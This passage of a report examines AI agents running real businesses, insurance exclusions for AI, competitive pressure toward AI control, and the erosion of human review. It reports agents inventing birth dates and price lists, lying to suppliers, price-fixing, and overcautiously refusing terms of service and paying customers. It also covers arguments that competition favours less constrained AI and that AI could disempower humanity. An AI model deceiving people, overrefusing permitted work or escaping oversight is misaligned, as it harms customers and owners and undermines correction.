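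Almost all of the agents also spent most of their time inactive, having set the computer to wake them later. One was inactive for more than 40 hours straight. So they made little use of an AI's ability to work around the clock.

People at Bottleneck Labs stopped the damage by cancelling the invoices and shutting down the accounts. The agents had spent about $360 on purchases, while the computing to run them had cost about $2,800, or $400 for each agent. The AI itself can therefore be by far the largest expense for a business this small. The result was the reverse in Vending-Bench 2, where GPT-6 Sol ran a vending machine for a simulated year at a computing cost of $104.

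### Fifteen start-ups in 77 hours

*Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench), which Andon Labs published on 5 December 2026, is the most recent trial and the most thorough test of whether current models can start a business from nothing. It had three leading models come up with their own ideas and sell to real customers. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each founded five businesses, with $1,000 for each business. The businesses opened on 30 November and ran for 77 hours.

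*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) gives the fullest account of the rules. Each business had an American bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, a website, a browser and email, and the agents could start subagents. They could not send unsolicited sales messages, which ruled out the methods that Grok and Qwen had used in Bottleneck Labs' trial. They had to make refunds easy, deliver within 24 hours, and sell something that a customer couldn't get just by asking a chatbot.

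All fifteen businesses lost money.

| Model | Businesses, with the loss of each | Sales | Revenue | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Exhibit Volume $18, Shack Atlas $30, Nolan Drawing Office $64, Jolly Take $81, Gathered Portrait $254 | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Tacky & Bright $95, Translated by Tomorrow $104, Rescheck Desk $134, Santa Picked Up $177, Same Day Funeral Programs $503 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
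| Gemini 4 Neon | Pine & Crew $130, ClearLoad $265, Hearthwish $273, Giltpost $303, DayRun Print $311 | 1 | $128 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but came first because the ranking is by average profit. A model that did nothing for 77 hours would have ranked higher. Andon Labs said Astra had worked out that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy, but 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) also notes that this conclusion rested more on pessimism than on data. Astra spent only $65 per business on advertising and refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. It read the 24-hour rule so strictly that it turned away people who were ready to pay, including a Santa actor who was available in time.

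Fable was the only model that sold steadily. Its energy reports for building permits brought in $316 and its funeral programmes $338, so its other five sales totalled only about $44. The funeral business had both the highest revenue and the biggest loss of the fifteen businesses. It lost $503, so it must have spent about $841 of its $1,000 to make two sales.

All twelve sales came through Google advertisements. Fable turned 1.7 per cent of clicks into purchases, compared with about 4 per cent for a typical business run by people. Its five businesses spent roughly $1,711, or $156 for each sale, and an average sale brought in $63. At a 4 per cent rate, the same clicks would have produced about 26 sales and $1,640 in revenue. If the extra sales had cost nothing to deliver, the five businesses would have lost about $70 in total, or $14 each. So Fable wasn't hopelessly far from breaking even,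 and the main problem was persuading visitors to buy. A three-day-old website lacks the reputation that helps established firms do this.

Gemini 4 Neon was the most independent. It finished tasks that the other models passed to a human, but twice it did so by entering invented birth dates on sign-up forms, and it promised customers things it didn't have yet. Fable refused to enter a false birth date. Astra asked for human help 21 times. In this trial, the more independent models were more willing to make things up, although three models are too few to show a general pattern.

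Andon Labs supplied the money and the accounts, and people handled the steps that an agent would not or could not take alone. The losses exclude computing costs, which Andon Labs did not publish. If computing cost close to the $400 per agent in Bottleneck Labs' 72-hour trial, it would have added about $6,000 to the total loss of $2,742, though prices vary by model.

Five businesses per model are also too few to rank the models confidently. Losses vary so much within each group that the $113 difference between Astra's and Fable's averages is only about 1.3 times its standard error (the typical size of a difference due to chance). The gap between Astra and Neon is about three times its standard error, so it is less likely to be luck. But Neon lost more money mainly because it tried to sell something, so the ranking mostly reflects how little each model spent. Andon Labs concluded that leading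 models can't yet run a profitable business alone but are getting close, which fits Fable's results better than Astra's or Neon's.

### Which failures have shrunk

AI agents now lose track much less often during long runs. In early 2025 this was the main reason they failed at Vending-Bench, but the best models in Vending-Bench 2 work steadily through the whole simulated year. The improvement came partly from training models to handle long texts and partly from better note-taking and reminders. ZenML's *Long-Running Autonomous Agent Evaluation in Simulated and Real-World Business Environments* reports that agents still get worse over thousands of turns. Memory was also one of Fable 5.2's weaknesses with the vending machine.

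Agents are now harder to talk into discounts than Claudius was, but some have gone too far the other way. Both Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 refused refunds to customers in the simulation. An agent trained mainly to be helpful gives too much away, while one focused on its final balance may cheat people who can't easily complain. Owners would probably notice excessive generosity sooner, since it shows up in the accounts as a loss.

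Pricing has improved as well, but only from bad to mediocre. Claudius sold goods at a loss because it hadn't checked what they cost. The newer models check their costs, but they still pay suppliers too much and spend more on advertising than the resulting sales are worth.

AI agents running businesses seem increasingly overcautious. Fable placed small orders, Astra refused to accept terms of service, and some agents slept for most of three days. Nothing quite like this happened in the first Project Vend shop, where Claudius agreed to almost anything. Some of this caution may be a side effect of safety training, and agents that suspect they are being tested have another reason to be careful. Caution also has benefits. Astra's businesses lost the least money, and Andon Labs never caught its predecessor GPT-6 Astra in a lie. But a business that avoids losses by not trading can't provide its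 owner with a living.

AI agents' false statements have shifted from confusion to purposeful deception. Claudius was confused when it said it would wear a blue blazer, and nobody gained from the claim. Opus 5.5's invented price list and Mona's borrowed names served a purpose, and at least one of these lies worked. This kind of dishonesty is more dangerous for an owner who judges an agent by its profits, because a successful lie increases them. It won't necessarily get worse with each new model, though. Opus 5.5 stopped the price-fixing that Opus 5 had practised in every game, but it kept lying to suppliers.

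### From tiny firms to large ones

None of these trials shows that a business runs better under an AI. The two that came closest, the office shop and the first of Skyfall's acquisitions, had no human-run business to compare with. But the failures are also weak evidence against Sotala's claim. Few people could invent a product, build a website and make a profit within 77 hours, and MMM-Bench had no human participants. A fair comparison would have given five human founders $1,000 each and the same rules.

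The trials leave out much of what makes a large company hard to run. Luna and Mona manage a few employees each, and no agent in these trials has had to close a factory, address a regulator's concerns or buy a competitor. The trials also leave out much of what an AI could offer a large company, where its advantage in information is greatest.

The trials also require more independence than a company would need to give an AI. An agent that founds a business alone has to be adequate at everything, since one weak skill, such as persuading visitors to buy, can make the business fail. An AI that can't do this could still make most of the decisions in a company where people cover its weaknesses. For example, a large company could let an AI set prices and order stock while people handled sales. Companies already give many office tasks to models that fall short of the employee standard Hong applied,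 and people correct the results.

Errors would also do more damage in a large company. Bottleneck Labs could cancel Qwen's invoices because there were few of them and people were watching. A telephone company's billing agent could send false invoices to millions of customers before anyone noticed. Andon Labs and Bottleneck Labs also expected their agents to fail and kept the stakes low. A company that had cut its staff to save money might have nobody left to correct its agent's mistakes.

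A better test would follow many existing businesses for a year or more, with AI managers in a random half of them. If annual revenue growth typically varied by 50 percentage points between small businesses, detecting a 20-point difference between AI and human managers would take about 100 businesses in each group, by a standard rule of thumb. Skyfall has only three businesses and no comparison group.

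## Competition and liability: what pushes companies towards AI control and what holds them back

Whether companies hand over control depends partly on how well an AI can run a business, which trials of AI managers measure. It also depends on who pays for the AI's mistakes and what happens to companies that wait. In 2016 Sotala debated both questions on the web forum LessWrong with the co-founder of a start-up that had raised more than $75 million. The co-founder rejected the claim, now step 4 of the argument, that rivals would have to follow a company that put an AI in charge.

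### The founder's case that AI would only advise

The founder argued that companies automate two kinds of work: narrow tasks, and tasks where someone else bears the consequences of mistakes. A restaurant chain can use a machine to cook burgers because it has already worked out every step of the job, and it can hire a cook again if the machine fails. But if an AI in charge of strategy chooses the wrong product, the company may lose hundreds of millions of dollars, and it discovers the mistake only after the product has failed.

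The founder also expected even superhuman AI systems to make more mistakes than people for a good while, until the technology matured. Shareholders would hold the directors personally responsible for those mistakes, and the directors' insurer would refuse to pay because managers had deliberately removed themselves from decision-making. The founder wrote that executives and investors are terrified of extra risk, so they would let AI recommend decisions but not make them.

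Sotala replied that trading firms already trusted software with enormous sums, and that a human strategist could make an equally expensive mistake. A company could also treat an AI like a junior employee, supervising it closely at first and giving it more responsibility as people come to trust it. Shareholders and insurers might not consider that irresponsible, and some private companies have no outside shareholders.

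Comparing an AI to a junior employee helps more with the question of blame than with the problem of results that arrive late. Directors with evidence of five years of good purchasing decisions by an AI would have a reasonable defence if it later made a bad one, even though a good record on small decisions is weak evidence about large ones. Boards have the same problem with people, and they still promote executives based on their record in smaller jobs.

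### How Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes

Sotala's example of a trading firm was Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares. On 1 August 2012 a software fault cost it $440 million, according to early reports. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, later put the loss at more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how it happened.

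Knight had written new code for the software that sent its orders to the exchanges. A technician copied the code to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked. The eighth server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched that function on. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that stopped the old function once an order was complete, and had not retested it. So when customers' orders reached the eighth server, it kept trading after the orders were filled.

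In 45 minutes, 212 small orders led to more than 4 million trades, and Knight lost roughly $10 million a minute. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others.

People were overseeing Knight's systems the whole time. Before the market opened, the systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but staff did not usually read such messages. Senior staff saw the trades piling up in an account with a $2 million limit, and the total eventually grew to more than 3,000 times that limit. Their monitoring screen did not show the limit, and Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which set off the old function on those servers too.

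Another participant in the 2016 discussion objected that trading software is a poor model for an AI manager, because people watch it closely and separate systems limit what it can do. They added that the sophisticated part usually only predicts prices, and simple rules turn the predictions into trades. Sotala answered that if the separate limits are also software, people have still handed the decisions to software. Someone else pointed out that an AI barred from making trades above a certain size could split a larger trade into two smaller ones.

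Knight's case supports both sides. The faulty software was not AI, and its job was much narrower than running a company. But Knight did let it commit billions of dollars without anyone's approval, and the separate limits meant to make this safe failed. The case has no bearing on the founder's worry about slow results, because a trading loss shows up within minutes, while a bad product may take years to fail.

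The consequences for Knight were severe, but they didn't deter automation. Knight's shares had lost about three quarters of their value by the next day, and investors had to put in some $400 million to save the company. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty against the company, in its first case under a 2010 rule on market access, but charged no individual director. It also made Knight hire a consultant to review its controls, but did not ask it to go back to having people place the orders.

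### What insurers have excluded since

The founder's prediction about insurers has partly come true. Until recently, ordinary business policies covered losses caused by AI because they did not mention it, which lawyers call "silent AI". Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, explains why this worries insurers. One badly adjusted AI vision system on a production line can pass an entire faulty batch, so the insurer gets thousands of identical claims instead of one. Insurers also have little history on which to base prices.

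In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes the standard forms that most American liability insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes coverage for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation "arising out of" generative AI. These policies pay for harm to other people, so even without the exclusions they would not cover a company's own losses from a failed product.

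Directors have more reason to worry about an exclusion that the insurer Berkley introduced in 2025 for policies that protect directors, professionals and trustees. According to the National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, the exclusion applies to claims based on "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Hidden C-Suite Risk Of AI Failures* questions whether policyholders, or even insurers, can tell which of a company's systems count as AI.

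The founder had expected insurers to penalise managers who stopped taking part in decisions. Berkley's exclusion applies to any use of AI, so directors who asked an AI for advice could lose their cover along with directors who let it decide. Such an exclusion gives companies a reason to avoid AI, but it gives companies that already use AI no further reason to keep a person in charge.

It isn't clear how widely insurers use these exclusions. The Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from an association of American insurance agents, covers the forms that insurers filed with state regulators between January and late April. Seven insurers accounted for more than 60 per cent of the filings on generative AI, and regulators rejected fewer than 1 per cent. But an insurer that files a form may never use it. In July, Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI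 Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported that the Verisk executive who helped write the standard exclusions did not know how many insurers were adopting them. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) still described most insurers as silent on AI.

Losses have been small so far. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said in October that there had been "very limited claim activity to date" and warned that broad exclusions would cause confusion, according to *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026). Some insurers see a chance to sell new cover for AI. Munich Re offers it, and so does the start-up Armilla, in partnership with Lloyd's.

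Analysts of the 2026 filings expect insurers to divide AI exclusions into blanket ones and narrower ones that exempt AI use a company discloses and can audit. The narrower type would be much closer to what the founder had in mind, because a company would pay more or lose its cover if it let an AI act without records that people could check.

### How much authority large companies give AI

Large companies are adopting AI quickly. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites Census Bureau figures showing that 42 per cent of American companies with at least 250 employees used AI in August 2026, up from 33 per cent in January. Across American businesses of all sizes, the share was 22 per cent.

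These figures don't distinguish companies that use AI to draft emails from those that let it set prices. Companies' own publications also reveal little about how much authority they give AI. Saeri and colleagues searched public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies for mentions of 24 risks from AI. They estimate that 62 per cent of the 1,000 largest companies, give or take about 8 percentage points, acknowledged none of them. Almost no company acknowledged the risk that competition would lead to deploying AI at the expense of safety. A company may manage a risk without publishing anything about it, but outsiders can't easily find out whether it has handed over important decisions to AI.

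The consultancy BCG wrote in 2025 that no company without human staff yet existed. It also found that about half of the AI start-ups it examined were selling replacements for particular jobs, and more than a tenth wanted to automate whole teams or departments. BCG sells advice on adopting AI, so it has an interest in making the change seem urgent. If its figures are right, though, a large company can come under AI control by buying AI replacements for one department at a time, without its board voting on whether an AI should run the company.

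The AI-run companies with published results are all tiny, so the founder's forecast of AI as an adviser has so far described large companies better than Sotala's has, at least for strategy. For some routine work, Anthropic's figures on whole tasks handed over through its programming interface suggest that businesses already have AI do the work rather than just advise on it.

### Why a start-up might go first

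The founder's argument depends on the people who choose AI control also paying for its failures. Owners of a new company often would not. Suppose that putting an AI in charge gains $30 million with probability 0.9 and loses $400 million with probability 0.1. A large company that would bear the whole loss can expect

0.9 × $30 million − 0.1 × $400 million = −$13 million

and should refuse. Now suppose that the owners of a start-up have put in $5 million. Limited liability means that they can lose only that, so they can expect

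0.9 × $30 million − 0.1 × $5 million = $26.5 million

and should accept. If the AI fails, the other $395 million of losses falls on lenders, suppliers, customers or strangers. For everyone taken together, the gamble is still worth −$13 million.

The large company should go ahead only if the chance of failure is below 30/430, or about 7 per cent, while the start-up should go ahead at anything below 30/35, or about 86 per cent. Better AI could eventually reduce the risk enough for the large company, but the start-up has no reason to wait.

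Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) explains that people who can't pay for the harm they might cause have too little reason to prevent it. One remedy is to make them buy insurance. A fair premium for the $395 million that the start-up can't pay would be a tenth of that, or $39.5 million, which would turn its expected gain of $26.5 million into an expected loss of $13 million. But if insurers exclude AI and nobody requires the start-up to have cover, it can go ahead uninsured. The new exclusions may therefore hold back established companies, which have a lot to protect, more than start-ups.

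The example exaggerates the start-up's opportunities. A company with $5 million seldom has the chance to earn $30 million, let alone do $400 million of damage. Knight could lose so much because banks and brokers already trusted it with a large part of the market. Big customers also tend to ask new suppliers for proof of insurance, even where the law doesn't require it.

Large companies could limit their losses in a similar way by putting an AI in charge of a separate subsidiary with $5 million of capital. If the subsidiary failed, its parent would usually lose only its investment and some of its reputation. BCG suggests, for other reasons, that established companies consider building new businesses around AI agents instead of converting their existing ones.

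### How long it would take to win half a market

If some companies did move first and did better, AI control could spread without any existing company changing its mind. Suppose AI-run companies have 1 per cent of a market, so their sales are 1/99 of everyone else's. They have half the market when the two are equal, which means that they must grow 99-fold relative to their rivals. If their size relative to rivals grows by a fraction *g* each year, this takes

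ln 99 / ln(1 + *g*) years

At 20 per cent a year, that is about 25 years. At 50 per cent, it is about 11.

| Years from the start | AI-run share if relative size grows 20% a year | AI-run share if relative size grows 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 2% | 7% |
| 10 | 6% | 37% |
| 15 | 13% | 82% |
| 20 | 28% | 97% |
| 25 | 49% | over 99% |

In the slower case, most of the change comes after the first ten years, when AI-run companies would still have only 6 per cent of the market and could easily seem like a niche. By the time their share is large, they may be too important to the economy for a government to restrict them without significant economic harm.

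The growth rates are illustrative, since no trial has yet shown that AI-run companies grow faster than others. The calculation also assumes that regulators do nothing for 25 years and that new companies can enter the market and expand freely, which is not true where they need licences, factories or a long-standing reputation.

The most important assumption is that the advantage lasts. Rivals can buy the same AI models, and once they use them equally well, they stop falling behind. If they catch up by putting AI in charge too, AI control spreads faster than in the table, but if human managers with AI advisers can do just as well, it stops spreading. The founder and Sotala disagreed about whether they can, and the evidence so far doesn't settle it.

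Badly run companies can also often survive in ordinary markets. Chad Syverson reported in *What Determines Productivity?* (2011) that in a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant near the top gets almost twice as much output from the same inputs as a plant near the bottom. Human-run companies could therefore survive for a long time with a moderate disadvantage, so Step 4 requires either a large advantage for AI or a lot of time.

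### What competition selects for

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, extended this reasoning from companies to the AI systems themselves. Branwen's objection that companies cannot copy themselves does not apply to AI systems. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that AI systems meet all the conditions for natural selection. Companies adapt them to different jobs, developers build new versions from old ones, and customers copy whatever works.

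*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes how companies might gradually hand control to AI. At first, people carefully check what the AI produces. After months or years without needing to correct anything, companies drop the checks to save money. Their instructions also become vaguer. A company that used to describe each advertisement in detail tells the AI to run a new campaign based on what worked before, and then gives it a bank account and the power to hire and fire. In this scenario, companies that resist handing over control lose out to their competitors.

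Hendrycks adds that competition favours AI systems with weaker constraints. A system told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told not to break it. It might rarely use the extra options, but it would outperform the more constrained system whenever they gave it an advantage. So even if most developers built scrupulous systems, the less scrupulous ones might spread.

Andon Labs' simulations give this prediction mixed support, since lying saved one model money but an honest model earned more. A system that is much better at the job can be honest and still compete. Selection would favour dishonesty mainly among systems of similar ability, and only where customers, courts and developers did not punish it. Developers also design their systems deliberately, unlike biological evolution, and can remove bad behaviour between versions, as the end of Opus's price-fixing suggests.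 Hendrycks answers that developers also face competitive pressure and may not keep up such efforts if doing so reduces sales.

### A race to remove safeguards

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) use a mathematical model to explain how competition can erode safety. They designed it for teams racing to build the first powerful AI, but note that it also applies to other races where finishing first brings a large advantage. One could read it as a race between companies to replace human managers, with "safety" standing for the human checks they keep.

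Each of *n* teams has an ability drawn at random between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster for everyone. If the project succeeds, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*. In a disaster, every team gets 0. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* enmity. It is 0 if teams don't care who wins and 1 if losing to a successful rival is as bad as a disaster.

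Suppose that nobody knows anyone's ability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains *εse*/*µ*. The cost is a higher chance of disaster if it wins, which happens with probability 1/*n*, so it loses *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the two are equal, which gives

*s* = *µ*/(*en*)

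or full safety if that comes to more than 1.

With *µ* = 1, two teams that can't bear to lose (*e* = 1) choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five such teams, it is 80 per cent. If the two teams mind losing only half as much (*e* = 0.5), they take every precaution. Larger differences in ability (a larger *µ*) also reduce the risk, because a team then gains less by cutting corners.

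More surprisingly, information about ability makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent, whether each team knows only its own ability or both teams' abilities. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut safety. Companies that publish sales figures, and AI developers that publish benchmark scores, regularly give their competitors this kind of information.

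Most business competition is milder than this. Several companies can make money in the same market, so finishing second seldom ruins a company. In the model, a disaster also hurts every team equally, whereas a company ruined by its AI usually leaves its customers to its rivals. If the losing company takes over the whole market whenever the winner fails, the same reasoning with two companies, *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1 gives a safety level of 0.75, and the chance of failure falls from 50 to 25 per cent. Cautious companies can gain by waiting if they can survive until a reckless rival fails. The original model fits better where one company's failure would hurt everyone, as in banking, or where the first to succeed takes nearly all the customers.

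### Whether AI will run almost all companies

In *Will almost all future companies eventually be founded and run by autonomous AIs?*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes uses that question to find out why people disagree about the future of human control. He lists the reasons people give for answering no and rejects most of them.

Byrnes agrees with those who think the best humans will always run companies better than large language models, but he expects other kinds of AI to be invented. He disagrees that no AI could ever do better than the best humans, arguing that human brains prove such ability is physically possible and that an AI could also gather experience from thousands of businesses at once. Even if AIs only ever equalled the best human founders, people could run as many copies as there were chips for, so AI-run companies would soon outnumber the rest.

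Others expect laws to prevent AI from running companies. Byrnes thinks companies would easily get around such laws by having a person sign the papers while AI made the decisions. Similarly, in *Looking back from 2041*, a fictional history of the next fifteen years, most new companies are essentially AI-run, and the people in posts that the law reserves for humans increasingly leave the work to AI.

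The answer closest to the founder's is that entrepreneurs would rather stay in charge and ask AI for advice. Byrnes would like this to be true, but argues that one person who thought otherwise could be enough. That person could let AI build 100,000 businesses at once, instead of building one great business with AI advice, and put the profits into starting more.

With present systems this would lose a lot of money. The fifteen businesses in Andon Labs' MMM-Bench lost an average of $183 each in 77 hours, so 100,000 like them would have lost about $18 million. Byrnes is writing about much more capable AI, however, and once the average business made even a small profit, the owner would gain from running many copies. The copies would still compete with one another for customers, so the 100,000th would probably earn much less than the first.

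Byrnes also answers no to the question, but for more drastic reasons. Either the world will permanently ban AI research before AI can run companies well, or, more likely in Byrnes's view, AIs will kill or disempower humanity and then have no use for companies. The argument about companies is meant to make people doubt that humans will stay in charge by default, and it doesn't depend on that forecast.

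One reader of the post suggested an arrangement between the founder's and Byrnes's. AI might outperform a whole hierarchy of human managers fairly soon, because it avoids their conflicting interests and can make far more decisions. But an excellent human chief executive with AI managers might outperform AI alone for much longer. That chief executive would depend on AI systems for nearly everything they knew about the company.

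## How authority moves from managers to AI systems through delegation and upgrades

A chief executive who learns nearly everything about the company from AI systems can still overrule them, but will seldom know enough to see a reason to. A company can reach this point without anyone choosing it, through small changes in what its AI systems are allowed to do and what they are able to do.

### Wider permissions and better software

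Sotala's 2018 chapter describes two ways for AI systems to gain control inside a company. The company can let an existing system do more, or it can add new AI capabilities by upgrading that system or installing another. The two often overlap. When an upgraded system takes over a step a person used to do, the system becomes more powerful and the process involves one fewer person.

Suppose the purchasing AI at Marlow Fittings may place orders of up to $1,000 without approval. If the owner decides to raise the limit to $5,000, the AI gains authority even though its software has not changed. But if the software company then releases a version that can negotiate prices, Marlow may receive it in a routine update, without anyone at Marlow deciding that an AI should negotiate with its suppliers.

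The new version also inherits the old one's permissions. Marlow set the $5,000 limit because the AI had a good record of reordering at list prices. The limit now covers negotiated deals, although the AI has no record of negotiating.

### Purchasing in five stages

A company can hand over a function such as purchasing in five stages.

| Stage | What the AI does | What the purchasing manager does |
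|---|---|---|
| Advice | Suggests what to order | Chooses and places every order |
| Approval of each action | Prepares the orders | Approves or rejects each one |
| Approval of exceptions | Sends ordinary orders | Approves large or unusual ones |
| Monitoring | Sends all orders | Watches spending and can stop the system |
| No review | Sends all orders | Does other work |

Each transfer of authority has an ordinary reason. At first the manager copies the AI's suggestions into the order system, so letting the AI prepare the orders saves time. At this second stage the manager is "in the loop" and approves every order. After approving several hundred without a change, the manager no longer wants to see the small ones. Later, waiting for approval of the exceptions delays deliveries, so the manager lets those go out too. At this fourth stage the manager is "on the loop" and only watches the monthly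 totals. After a year without trouble, the owner gives the manager other work. Competition adds pressure to drop the checks, but all of this could happen without it.

The third stage gives people less control than it seems to, because someone has to decide which orders are unusual enough to show the manager. If the AI decides, it will send out any bad order that it mistakes for a normal one.

Amazon went through a similar process years before today's AI agents, in a programme called Hands off the Wheel. The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported that algorithms took over forecasting demand, ordering stock and negotiating prices. At first, managers could easily override them, for example by ordering more of a product that a brand was about to advertise heavily. As the algorithms proved accurate, Amazon increasingly discouraged overrides, and managers who had to justify each one became reluctant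 to make them. Kantrowitz writes in *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters* that the programme eventually covered the whole retail business, and that suppliers now often negotiate with a computer portal.

Amazon's leaders deliberately automated purchasing, and the company says it did this to free staff to build new products. But managers seem to have gradually lost the power to override the system's decisions, as doing so came to take more effort than it was worth.

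Staff sometimes resist such changes. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don't like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026) relays a Business Insider report that warehouse managers were overriding or disabling new staffing software, and that Amazon planned to enforce its use more strictly.

A company may also have good reasons to stop at different stages for different goods. Chicago Booth's *Robotic and human buyers* describes research on retail ordering in which algorithms made the final decisions. The algorithms did best with slow-moving stock, and people did better in some other cases.

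### Formal authority without real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models how a manager can lose control while keeping the full right to decide. The manager can choose a project, and a subordinate can suggest one. The manager learns the projects' value with probability *E*, and the subordinate learns it with probability *e*.

An informed manager picks the best project for the company. An uninformed manager accepts an informed subordinate's suggestion, because choosing blindly would probably be worse. The subordinate therefore decides in effect with probability

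(1 − *E*)*e*

Suppose the subordinate is Marlow's purchasing AI, with *E* = 0.6 and *e* = 0.7. The manager really decides in 60 per cent of cases and the AI in 28 per cent (0.4 × 0.7). In the other 12 per cent, neither knows enough and no order goes out. An upgrade raises *e* to 0.95, and the manager checks less, so *E* falls to 0.2. The AI now decides in 76 per cent of cases (0.8 × 0.95), although the manager can still reject any order.

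The manager need not be lazy to check less. In the model, the company's expected gain is

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − the cost of checking

where *B* is the profit from the best choice and *α* is the share of it that the company gets, on average, when the subordinate chooses. Raising *E* slightly is worth (1 − *αe*)*B* per unit, which shrinks as the AI improves. Suppose *α* is 0.93 and the cost of checking rises with the square of *E*. If 0.6 was the best value of *E* before the upgrade, the best value afterwards is 0.2. Marlow's gain, after the cost of checking, rises from 76 to 90 per cent of *B*. It would rise only to 85 per cent if the manager went on checking as much as before.

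This holds only if the manager is right about *α*. Suppose the AI's choices are really worth half as much as the best ones, perhaps because it favours suppliers whose offers look good on paper. Upgrading the AI and checking it less then lowers Marlow's gain from 64 to 57 per cent of *B*, whereas the upgrade alone would have raised it to 69 per cent. A manager who checks less is also less likely to discover the mistake.

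Aghion and Tirole's main reason for a boss to give up formal authority is that human subordinates put more effort into finding good projects when the boss can't overrule them. This hardly applies to an AI system, which presumably doesn't need that encouragement, so an owner can keep the formal right to overrule it and lose little.

The model also predicts that subordinates gain real authority when the boss is overloaded or a decision is urgent. AI systems can create both conditions by making more decisions and making them faster.

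Even a manager who studies every decision may have less control than the model suggests, because *E* assumes that the manager can find out about all the projects. Park points out that an AI that selects the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even if managers approve each decision. If Marlow's manager hears only about three suppliers the AI shortlisted, studying them carefully won't reveal a better fourth supplier.

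### Forty decisions a day

Suppose Marlow sells 2,000 products, and the AI decides once a day whether to reorder each of them. A manager who can properly examine 40 decisions a day sees 2 per cent of them. If the AI reconsiders every product ten times a day to catch changes in suppliers' prices, it makes 20,000 decisions a day. The manager then sees 0.2 per cent, and Marlow would need 500 managers to examine every decision.

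If 1 per cent of the decisions are wrong and the manager checks 40 chosen at random each day, the manager finds a mistake about every two and a half days in both cases. But the number of mistakes the manager misses rises from just under 20 a day to just under 200.

Random checks can still measure quality well. In a year of 250 working days, the manager would examine 10,000 decisions, enough to estimate an error rate of 1 per cent to within about 0.2 percentage points. But the checks offer almost no protection against a single disastrous order, because the manager would have only a 1 in 500 chance of seeing it.

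Software development provides the best record so far of what a company does when AI produces more than people can check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at one company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal for each engineer to complete twice as many pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before the company adopts it.

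The company reached the goal in ten months. Pull requests roughly tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

On these figures, people reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month and approved roughly twice as many as before without a comment. Late in the study, the company began to approve some changes automatically after an AI review.

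Code quality did not visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and He and colleagues found no sign of extra bug fixes soon after AI-written changes were merged. This suggests that much of the lost human review had been catching few problems, or that AI reviewers caught as many. But developers reverse a change only when someone notices a problem, and He and colleagues caution that their measures miss outages and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. The company judged success by the number of completed pull requests, which did not show that people were reviewing less.

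Reviewers elsewhere describe the same strain. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company and interviewed another 24. Of those who could compare, 56 per cent said keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI began writing code, and 22 per cent said it had become easier. Many also said that their reviews were less thorough than they wanted and that more authors could not explain their own changes. One developer said colleagues wanted their changes approved rather than reviewed.

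Developers who used AI to help review code did not find it easier to keep up, perhaps because the most overloaded reviewers were the ones who turned to it. Most did think it made their reviews better and faster, and 71 per cent said their reviewing had shifted towards larger questions such as design and intent. If AI handles the details reliably, that shift could leave people with the decisions that matter most. Some companies have gone further. Newman and colleagues cite StrongDM, whose instructions to its AI agents forbid human review of code.

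Human review hasn't declined equally everywhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined more than 2,000 open-source AI projects. People kept reviewing about 80 per cent of the changes that showed no trace of AI. They typically reviewed AI-written changes about 8 percentage points less often, but that gap disappears when contributors are weighted differently. Among the contributors who automated most extensively, whom the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50 per cent to below 30.

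### Whether reviewers notice mistakes

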